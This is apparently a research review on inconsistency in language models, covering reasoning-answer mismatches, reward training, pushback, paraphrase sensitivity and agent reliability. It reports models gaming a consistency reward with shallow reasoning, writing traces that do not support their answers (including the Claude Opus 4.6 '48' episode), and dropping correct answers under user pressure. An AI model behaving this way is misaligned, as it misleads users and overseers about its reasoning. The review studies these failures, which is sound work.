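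One response can be incoherent in several ways. In the cube example, the model also described each of the five buildings as the original with one cube moved, which conflicts with its conclusion. In the cleaner example, the answer agrees with the last step of the reasoning, so a checker that compares only the conclusion with the answer would miss the conflict.

*Beg to Differ* (2025) sorts responses into four cases, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning supports it. A response whose wrong answer follows from wrong steps is mistaken but coherent.

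When a model backtracks ("wait, that is wrong"), it withdraws the earlier step, so the trace contains none of these failures unless a later step or the answer uses that step again. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) therefore score backtracking and unresolved contradictions separately in *AbductionBench*.

Backtracking can still be a sign that a trace is incorrect. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning. Incorrect traces more often had serious reversals that continued and clustered towards the end.

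### Early measurements and newer detectors

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus on short commonsense questions, many of them about what a pronoun refers to. They called a response self-contradictory if it had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, wrong reasoning but a correct answer, or two steps that contradicted each other.

The second of these types doesn't require a contradiction. In one example, an analyst runs into "the attendant who kept raising his voice with customers", and the model has to decide whom "his" refers to. It argued that "his" indicates a man and therefore refers to the attendant. This is a bad argument, but it supports the answer the model gave. Such cases made up a large part of the total. The definition also leaves out responses in which wrong steps support one wrong answer and the model gives another, unless the steps contradict each other.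 The published rates are therefore an imprecise measure of how often a model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning.

With 50 questions per setting, the share of self-contradictory responses ranged from 2% for Claude 3 Opus, which had seen worked examples, to 60% for GPT-3.5, which had not. Both results are from a question set called WinoGender. GPT-3.5 answered 43 of the 50 questions correctly, yet 30 of its responses counted as self-contradictory. At most 7 of those 30 could have paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer, so at least 23 paired a correct answer with faulty reasoning. The models gave their answers before their reasoning in these tests, so the written reasoning cannot have produced the answers. Asking for the reasoning first gave a similar pattern.

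Two of the researchers then labelled 2,126 responses by what had gone wrong. Reasoning without errors could still ignore part of the evidence, or stop before linking it to the answer. Wrong reasoning typically relied on an irrelevant cause (as with "his"), assumed its conclusion, or misread the sentence. Giving GPT-4 these categories helped it detect self-contradictory responses, but its F1 score was only 52.2%, compared with 66.7% for people. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are self-contradictory with the share of self-contradictory responses that are flagged, and is 100% only if both are. The low human score suggests that the definition is hard to apply.

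Detectors have improved since then, at least on contradictions that researchers plant. In 2024, a step-by-step checker by Li, Luo and Du reached an F1 of about 55% on planted logical inconsistencies in mathematical solutions. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors in reasoning about moral questions with images. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught between 70% and 94% of the contradictions. People caught 69% and reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations with no planted error. The 2025 detection rates are shares of errors caught, so they are not directly comparable with F1 scores.

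Missing steps were much harder to spot than contradictions. The models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps, and people caught 39%. A missing step is harder to point to because it isn't in the text, whereas both halves of a contradiction are. Reasoning that supports no answer often lacks a step, so models and people probably detect it less often than they detect contradictions. People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to notice fewer errors.

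Comparing a trace's conclusion with the final answer is easier, because the checker doesn't have to judge any of the steps. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen2.5 models on this task, using a much larger model's labels as the standard. The 7-billion-parameter model found 94% of the mismatches, the 1.5-billion model 40%, and the 0.5-billion model 21%. Judging whether the reasoning really produced the answer is harder. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), model judges typically reached F1 scores of 65% to 77% on that task.

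### Why rewarding the answer neglects the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and the training makes successful attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, success depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one question. It calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

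Suppose a model makes four attempts at the juggler problem, whose answer is 4. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Reasoning ends with | Answer given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

The advantage applies to every token of the response, including the reasoning. Training therefore reinforces the wrong reasoning in the third row as strongly as the sound reasoning in the first. It also discourages the sound reasoning in the second row as strongly as the wrong reasoning in the fourth. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*.

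The problem is smaller than it looks from the table, because answers usually follow the reasoning. When they do, good reasoning earns more reward on average, so the outcome reward indirectly improves the reasoning. But if the model can find the answer another way, such as by recalling it or guessing from the options, it gets the same reward even when its reasoning doesn't support the answer.

Models can learn to answer correctly without writing valid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. It reports that models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but never wrote a valid reasoning trace. A high score on the answers is therefore no evidence that the written steps are sound, though the study doesn't conclude that the models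 did no useful reasoning internally.

Rewarding a model for a wrong answer can lead it to contradict its own reasoning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a case from the model's training. The model had to find the area of a triangle, which is 24, but the training data listed the answer as 48, and the model was rewarded for writing 48. It derived 24, wrote 48, corrected itself, and wrote 48 again. In its final response, it derived 24 but gave 48 as the answer.

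Anthropic traced the computation behind the answer "48" and found an internal feature that promotes this answer and was already active while the model read the problem. The model had apparently memorised 48, and it gave that answer despite its correct reasoning. Anthropic often saw such episodes on problems whose reference answers were wrong, but did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

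### What happens to the mismatch during training

Lin and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions from China's judicial examination, rewarding it for correct choices. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer, from 7% to 31%. By the end, the reasoning contradicted the answer in 23% of correct responses (285 of 1,236) and 42% of incorrect ones (365 of 878).

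Lin and colleagues divide these mismatches into three types. In over-exclusion, the reasoning rejects every option, but the model still picks one. In over-selection, the reasoning accepts several options, but the answer includes only some of them. In a dissociated answer, the reasoning settles on one option, but the model gives an unrelated one. Over-selection and dissociated answers accounted for most of the increase in mismatches, while over-exclusion grew only slightly. Lin and colleagues infer that the model had become less likely to reject wrong options.

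Huang, Huang and colleagues found a smaller change in a model that answers questions about images and videos. GRPO reduced the share of responses with consistent reasoning from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a video benchmark. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found declines, but of only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

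*CORA* is the largest of these studies. Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training. GPT-5 extracted each trace's conclusion and the final answer, and checked whether they agreed. A trace that reached no conclusion also counted as a mismatch. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were less common on spatial questions, which a model can often answer directly from the image, than on mathematics and puzzles.

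After training, the two 7-billion-parameter models had mismatch rates of 8% to 30% on the test questions. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had a rate of 100% on a set of puzzles called PuzzleVQA, meaning that its reasoning never supported its answer. It still answered 51% of the puzzles correctly, so those answers did not come from the reasoning it wrote.

When trace and answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. Training that rewards only the answer would be expected to produce this gap. But traces that reach no conclusion cannot have a correct one, which may account for part of it. How often the answer was correct despite a mismatch depended on the task. On PuzzleVQA, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses had a mismatch and a correct answer, and 3.6% had a mismatch and a wrong answer. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, the figures were 1.5% and 59%.

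Huang, Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Video-R1-7B, a model for reasoning about videos. On the MMVU benchmark, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. When the reasoning and answer don't match, it is therefore unsafe to assume that either one is more reliable.

When a model gives a correct answer after a wrong trace, it may have detected the error and corrected it without writing the correction down, rather than used a shortcut. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on traces with inserted errors and found that they often still gave the correct final answer. The effect persisted, especially in larger models, when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. These models must have recovered the answer from the flawed reasoning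 itself, since they could not ignore the trace and solve the problem again without the question.

### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

The obvious remedy is to reward agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier for this on about 90,000 labelled responses. It treats the task as natural language inference, with the question and the reasoning as the premise and "The final answer is ..." as the hypothesis. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that the two are consistent. On held-out responses, the classifier was right 97% of the time for puzzles and 81% for mathematics.

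They don't simply add this reward to the one for correctness. Suppose that all four responses in a group are correct and have consistency rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Adding 1 to each for correctness and normalising the sums gives advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, so small differences in consistency drive the whole update. CORA instead normalises the two rewards separately and then adds them with weights:

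advantage = α × normalised task reward + β × normalised consistency reward.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the advantages in the example are +0.5 and −0.5, because the task reward is the same for all four responses and so contributes nothing to them.

The table gives the percentage of responses with a mismatch, first after ordinary training and then after training with the consistency reward.

| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
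|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 → 12.4 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 74.9 → 55.5 | 100 → 99.9 | 96.6 → 99.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 → 8.6 | 10.8 → 9.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 | 30.2 → 5.0 | 16.5 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 → 9.1 | 25.5 → 25.0 | 10.1 → 15.1 | 32.7 → 24.1 | 31.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 → 7.4 | 15.8 → 8.3 | 9.9 → 6.5 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 2.5 |

Mismatch between reasoning and answer fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but in eight of those it fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The method worked best for the 7-billion-parameter models on puzzles. Mismatch rose for Qwen2-VL-2B on MathVision and AlgoPuzzleVQA, and for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MathVista. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write too little meaningful reasoning for the reward to improve. Accuracy rose in 15 combinations and fell in five. The largest drop was for Qwen2-VL-2B on MathVision,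 from 15.4% to 11.7%.

The MathVision mismatch rates are uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the table gives 15.8% before the consistency reward, but the paper's breakdown by correctness implies 61%. This may be because the table excludes responses without a readable trace and answer, while the breakdown counts them as mismatches. Both rates fall by about half with the consistency reward.

A model can also become more consistent without reasoning better. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini on the spatial questions, the reasoning and answer mismatched less often (6.0% instead of 7.4%), but accuracy fell to 75.3%, below the 77.8% from ordinary training. More responses had wrong reasoning that matched a wrong answer.

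The improvement can be shallow even in the examples the paper presents as successes. In the traffic cone example, the original model wrote that the cone looks smaller than the trailer and is therefore farther away. After the new training, the model again wrote that the cone looks smaller, but concluded from its "size and position" that it is closer. This conclusion matches the model's answer, but the argument for it is no better than before.

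Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to list the options that the reasoning supports, and penalised responses in which the list was unclear or differed from the answer. Consistent responses rose from 69% to 94% on the legal questions and from 81% to 90% on medical ones. The abstract also reports a gain of 7.5% in "final accuracy", which counts only answers that are both correct and consistent. Plain accuracy hardly changed on average (61.1% to 61.3%), and it fell from 58.5% to 56.4% on the legal questions.

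Models learned to exploit this reward too, by writing shorter and more superficial reasoning, which gives the checker less to flag. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues began with a short training stage that rewarded the model for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not its answer was correct. Without that stage, or with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, the quality of the reasoning declined.

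Huang, Huang and colleagues checked consistency without a separate checker by shuffling the answer options, giving the model its own earlier reasoning, and asking it to answer again. They gave the largest reward to responses for which both answers were correct and agreed. Consistency between reasoning and answer rose to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, slightly above the levels before reinforcement learning. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points on mathematics and 2.2 points on video questions.

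But the shuffling test partly measures whether a trace names its answer by letter or by content. If a trace ends with "the answer is (C)" and the options are then shuffled, a model that answers C again is following its reasoning literally. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the same answer after shuffling for only 5.9% of the questions in one video benchmark. Huang, Huang and colleagues attribute such low figures mainly to traces that name a letter. A model could therefore score better just by naming the option's content in its trace.

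### Answers that change under pushback

A mismatch can also appear during a conversation. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times, for nine rounds in total. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or consensus, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer, but no new evidence. A judge model, given only the reasoning, determined which answer the reasoning reached. Each round falls into one of four cases.

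| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reaches the correct answer | The model holds firm | "Unfaithful capitulation" |
| Reasoning does not | Correct despite the reasoning | Both are wrong |

Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where in the throat tonsillar tissue is commonly found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but then answered D. A mismatch alone does not show that the reasoning is unfaithful, despite the term "unfaithful capitulation" for such cases.

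For their main measurement, the researchers took the first round in which an initially correct answer turned wrong and counted how often the reasoning in that round was still correct. They tested Qwen3-32B both with and without a separate reasoning trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Questions | First wrong answers | Of these, with correct reasoning |
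|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | MT-Consistency | 67 | 34 (51%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | MT-Consistency | 179 | 23 (13%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | MMLU-Pro | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | MMLU-Pro | 82 | 12 (15%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MT-Consistency | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU-Pro | 17 | 9 (53%) |
| Gemma-4-31B, no separate trace | MT-Consistency | 21 | 4 (19%) |
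| Gemma-4-31B, no separate trace | MMLU-Pro | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning in a separate trace creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. The counts support a weaker version of this claim. With reasoning switched on, the number of wrong answers with correct reasoning rose from 23 to 34 on one set of questions and from 12 to 20 on the other, while the number with incorrect reasoning fell from 156 to 33 and from 70 to 20. The share of wrong answers with correct reasoning therefore rose from about 14% to 50% mostly because there were fewer wrong answers with incorrect reasoning. Overall, the model gave in much less often when it reasoned.

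The results for other models rest on 9 to 21 cases each, and the researchers treat them as suggestive. Only the Qwen3 family provides a well-powered comparison. All the models faced the same eight kinds of challenge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share for Qwen3-32B was 32% (8 of 25 cases). The researchers attribute the lower figure to the format, since the answer to such a problem is the last number in the calculation.

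The labels were fairly reliable. GPT-4o read 100 of the traces that the first judge had labelled as correct reasoning with a wrong answer. It extracted the same letter as the first judge from 86, a different letter from one, and no clear conclusion from the other 13. Some of these traces evidently reach a less definite conclusion than the label implies.

To find out where the wrong answer comes from, Li, Krishnan and Padman looked at the probabilities that Qwen3-32B assigned to each answer letter immediately after the trace. In 84% of the cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable. Its average probability was 0.82. They infer that something later in the response overrides the correct answer.

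Chance may account for some of these cases. With random sampling, a letter with a probability of 0.82 is not chosen 18% of the time, and the analysis selects exactly those cases. But chance alone would not explain why the failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter.

Changing an answer to match the reasoning can correct it when the reasoning is right, but Li, Krishnan and Padman found that doing this whenever the two disagreed lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. On MT-Consistency, 13% of the changes turned a wrong answer right and 56% turned a right answer wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning traces, which under pressure contain both the correct option and the user's wrong one, so a rewritten answer can end up as either. They think that detecting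 mismatches worked and only the rewriting failed.

But a repair can spoil only a correct answer, so more than half of the disagreements that triggered a repair on MT-Consistency must have involved a correct answer and a trace that seemed to reach a different one. The check with GPT-4o covered the other three cases in the two-by-two table but not this one. Whether the reasoning in these responses was wrong or the judge misread it, the model would have done better to keep its answer.

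## Different answers to the same question

A model can also change its answer when nobody challenges it. The cause can be the model's random choice of words, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, or a rephrased question. Many studies mix these causes, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Sampling, rounding and wording

Random sampling is the most familiar cause. Developers can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates them. They can also set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The output should then be the same every time, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

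In practice it often isn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the result back to 1000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds their sum to 1000, it gets 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001. The processors that run language models keep more digits, but they also add up a great many numbers, and the order matters in the same way.

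The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so rounding alone doesn't explain why two runs differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and when the batch size changes, the software may add the numbers in a different order. The output for one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling.

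The differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs on several kinds of processor. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Engineers can prevent these differences with software, described in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), that produces identical output however the server groups the requests.

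That software can't prevent changes caused by wording, because a reworded question is a different input. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers have to switch off sampling and run each wording more than once to see how much of the variation comes from rounding.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that agents, which are models that act through tools, give varying results even with sampling switched off (temperature 0). They tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, which involve fixing bugs in real software. They used two programs to connect the models to their tools and ran each setup ten times. With one of these programs, Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The spread between runs was never smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature. Some of it may come from the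 tools, whose timing can vary. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then tried different solutions.

Temperature 0 can also make a model worse. The average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### When variation is a fault

Variation is a fault when the answers conflict, or when a user needs to know in advance what the system will do. If a model gives two different answers to the juggler problem, at least one is wrong, but two different poems about a juggler can both be good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with flight software and reactor controls, where engineers treat unpredictable behaviour as a defect even if average performance is acceptable. The paper also measures whether an agent takes the same steps each time, but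 allows users to drop that measure for open-ended creative work.

Answers to the same question can differ without conflicting. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had four models answer 44 questions about a published simulation study and scored how similar the answers were in content, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models averaged 0.67 for questions about what the study did and 0.47 for questions about why. The drop was almost the same when one model answered repeatedly. A low score doesn't indicate a contradiction, since a decision can have several reasons and two answers may each mention a different one.

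Even in creative work, users may want some things to stay fixed. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how much the alien creatures that models invent differ from life on Earth. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 with five rewordings. The aliens can vary from one response to the next, but a benchmark of originality should not depend on how the prompt is phrased. However, the rewording with the highest score asked for an "organism" instead of a "creature", which may have changed the request, since "organism" also includes fungi.

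Removing rounding differences does not make a model's outputs less varied, because a new random seed still produces a different text. *Stochastic CHAOS* nonetheless argues against deterministic inference in general.

### Measuring the effect of wording

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of rewording. It tested 13 models on random subsets of two benchmarks of factual knowledge, SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), and two of mathematics, GSM8K (989 problems) and MATH-500 (152). The models answered without sampling.

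A study like this needs paraphrases that keep the original question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write them, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone", and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions had the same meaning, and a natural language inference model checked that each entailed the other. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

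Suppose a model answers the juggler problem in its original wording and in four paraphrases. It gives the correct answer, 4, to the original and one paraphrase, but answers 8 to the other three.

| Measure | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Is the answer to the original wording correct? | 1 |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly | 2/5 = 0.4 |
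| Majority-vote accuracy | Is the most frequent label "correct"? | 0 |
| Mismatch | Does the original's label differ from the most frequent one? | Yes |
| Non-determinism | Do the wordings receive at least two different labels? | Yes |
| Best-case accuracy | Is at least one wording answered correctly? | 1 |
| Strict accuracy | Are all wordings answered correctly? | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give this model full marks because it uses only the original wording. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between best-case and strict accuracy the "reliability gap". They also calculate the chance that two randomly chosen wordings receive different labels, which is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48 in the example.

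The results depend on what counts as a different label. If the three wrong answers were 8, 2 and 12, the majority would still be wrong when all three are labelled "incorrect". But if each number is its own label, 4 becomes the most frequent answer, the mismatch disappears, and the chance that two wordings disagree rises to 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. Faghih and colleagues calculated some of their measures for mathematics both ways.

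### Stable averages, unstable answers

Average accuracy across wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of the original accuracy, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions varied much more. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
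| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |

The averages are stable because gains and losses cancel. GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH-500 didn't change, yet the correctness label changed on almost 10% of the problems. About 5% must have gone from right to wrong, and about as many from wrong to right.

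Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions changed correctness and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting predictions. These peaks come from small Qwen models, and some of them have little to do with correctness. On the factual benchmarks, an answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Qwen3-1.7B answered about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in either case, so at most 1.7% can have changed between correct and not correct. The other 20 percentage points of its mismatch must come from questions that it answered incorrectly in one wording and declined to answer in another. This behaviour is erratic, but declining to answer doesn't contradict the incorrect answer.

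Faulty paraphrases are a bigger problem for the strong models. On GSM8K, people agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases had changed the problem and were spread randomly over sets averaging 8.4 paraphrases, about half the sets would contain at least one. A single faulty paraphrase is enough to give a set conflicting labels. Faulty paraphrases would also explain why average accuracy on GSM8K fell by a similar amount for every model, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, since even a strong model can't solve a problem that is missing a number.

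Faghih and colleagues tested whether faulty paraphrases caused the mismatches by also requiring GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. They conclude that the patterns stay the same, but this holds only for the weaker models. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Much of the better models' small instability on these problems therefore came from the paraphrases. The study also reports no control in which the models answered the same wording twice, so rounding in the models' computation may account for some of the changed answers.

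Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and all sizes were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. Neither removed the problem.

Best-case accuracy was well above ordinary accuracy, so Faghih and colleagues infer that models often have an answer stored but fail to retrieve it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct answer by chance when it can write anything. That is true of a model with no relevant information, but one that has narrowed a date down to three years has a good chance of giving the right one at least once in nine attempts, even if it hasn't stored the exact date.

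They also tried to recover this knowledge by having the model paraphrase a question before answering it. On SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but most of these mainly answered more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 percentage points in correct answers with almost no additional wrong ones.

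### Newer models

The strongest model in that study, GPT-4.1, was released in April 2025. Newer models seem more consistent, although none of the studies below uses checked paraphrases to count how often rewording a question changes whether a model answers correctly.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) took 15 questions about bird flu that people had asked in public, wrote five versions of each, and ran every version 30 times. Both models kept the same central meaning across repeats and versions. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5 scored higher for agreement across versions than across repeats of one version. Rewording evidently added little to the variation from sampling.

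In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), models answered four equivalent prompts written in different clinical styles. Agreement between a model's answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 and 0.96 in two experiments for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.75 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Several weaker open models changed their predictions substantially with the wording.

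High accuracy limits how often a model's answers can change between right and wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three conditions: no added prompt, a prompt that assigned it an expert persona, and a prompt that restricted its output format. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.8%, so at most about 4% of the questions can have been answered correctly under one condition and incorrectly under another. Answers can change more often on harder questions, where accuracy is lower.

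Open questions without an answer key are harder to score. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 270 users' questions about security and privacy. It reports consistent answers for 97.4% of the questions with Llama 4, 97.0% with GPT 5.5, 94.4% with Gemini 3.1, 92.2% with Claude 4.7 and 89.6% with Qwen 3. The test is lenient because a question passes if its answers are more likely to support each other than to be inconsistent, and one dissenting answer affects only nine of the 45 pairs.

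In one of the failures, Claude 4.7 gave conflicting answers when asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe. In one run it wrote that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validation of the domain, and in another that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality, and someone who reads only one of them has no reason to doubt it.

Models that search the web can also cite different sources when a question is reworded. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) compared the websites that models cited for 30 questions and their paraphrases. Gemini 3 Flash cited a different set of sites for every pair, with little overlap. GPT-5.4 cited a different set for 83% of pairs, and the older GPT-4o for 13%. These figures don't measure contradiction, because two answers can cite different sites and still agree, but the wording of a question may affect which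 sources a reader checks.

### Agents that repeat a task

An agent that changes a booking or pays a refund has to get it right every time, because the customer won't run it 20 times and pick the best result. Researchers therefore report two measures alongside the average success rate. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the estimates are

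pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87 and pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if runs are independent, a task with success probability p has a pass^k (the probability that all k runs succeed) of p to the power k. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would therefore succeed 20 times in a row on only about 12% of its tasks.

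Real agents are much less uniform. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, such as correcting a hotel booking or granting an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times, in conversation with a simulated user, and a program checked whether the model had changed the right records and no others.

| Model | Average success | All 20 attempts succeed |
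|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks, so its failures are concentrated in the other half. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is far more predictable. On the tasks that each model didn't always complete, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 22% of the time and Kimi-K3 about 48%. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, and it both succeeded and failed on 78% of the tasks. Some of this variation may come from the simulated user, whose replies may also differ between runs.

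Averages hide this kind of instability in coding too. In one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview's score on SWE-Bench-Verified averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. Yet in five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and only 15.5% every time (pass^5), leaving 37% with mixed results. The score stays stable because, as with paraphrases, the gains and losses mostly cancel over 500 tasks.

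Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in eight of ten runs scores 0.36. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that accuracy rose but reliability, which includes consistency, robustness and an agent's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly.

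Their measure of robustness to rewording divides the accuracy on paraphrased instructions by the accuracy on the original ones, so it can't detect gains and losses that cancel out. By this measure, GPT-4o would score 0.99 out of 1 on the MATH-500 problems above, even though the label changed on almost one in ten.

Retrying helps with an unstable agent, but not with one that makes the same mistake each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents three attempts at each analytical task, includes a class of tasks on which failures recur. In that class, 11 of the 13 agents completed no task correctly on all three attempts, and the best did so on 11% of tasks.

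### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of failure. They want to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like "a hot mess". They borrow a standard identity from statistics:

error = squared bias + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and approaches 1 if its mistakes come purely from scatter.

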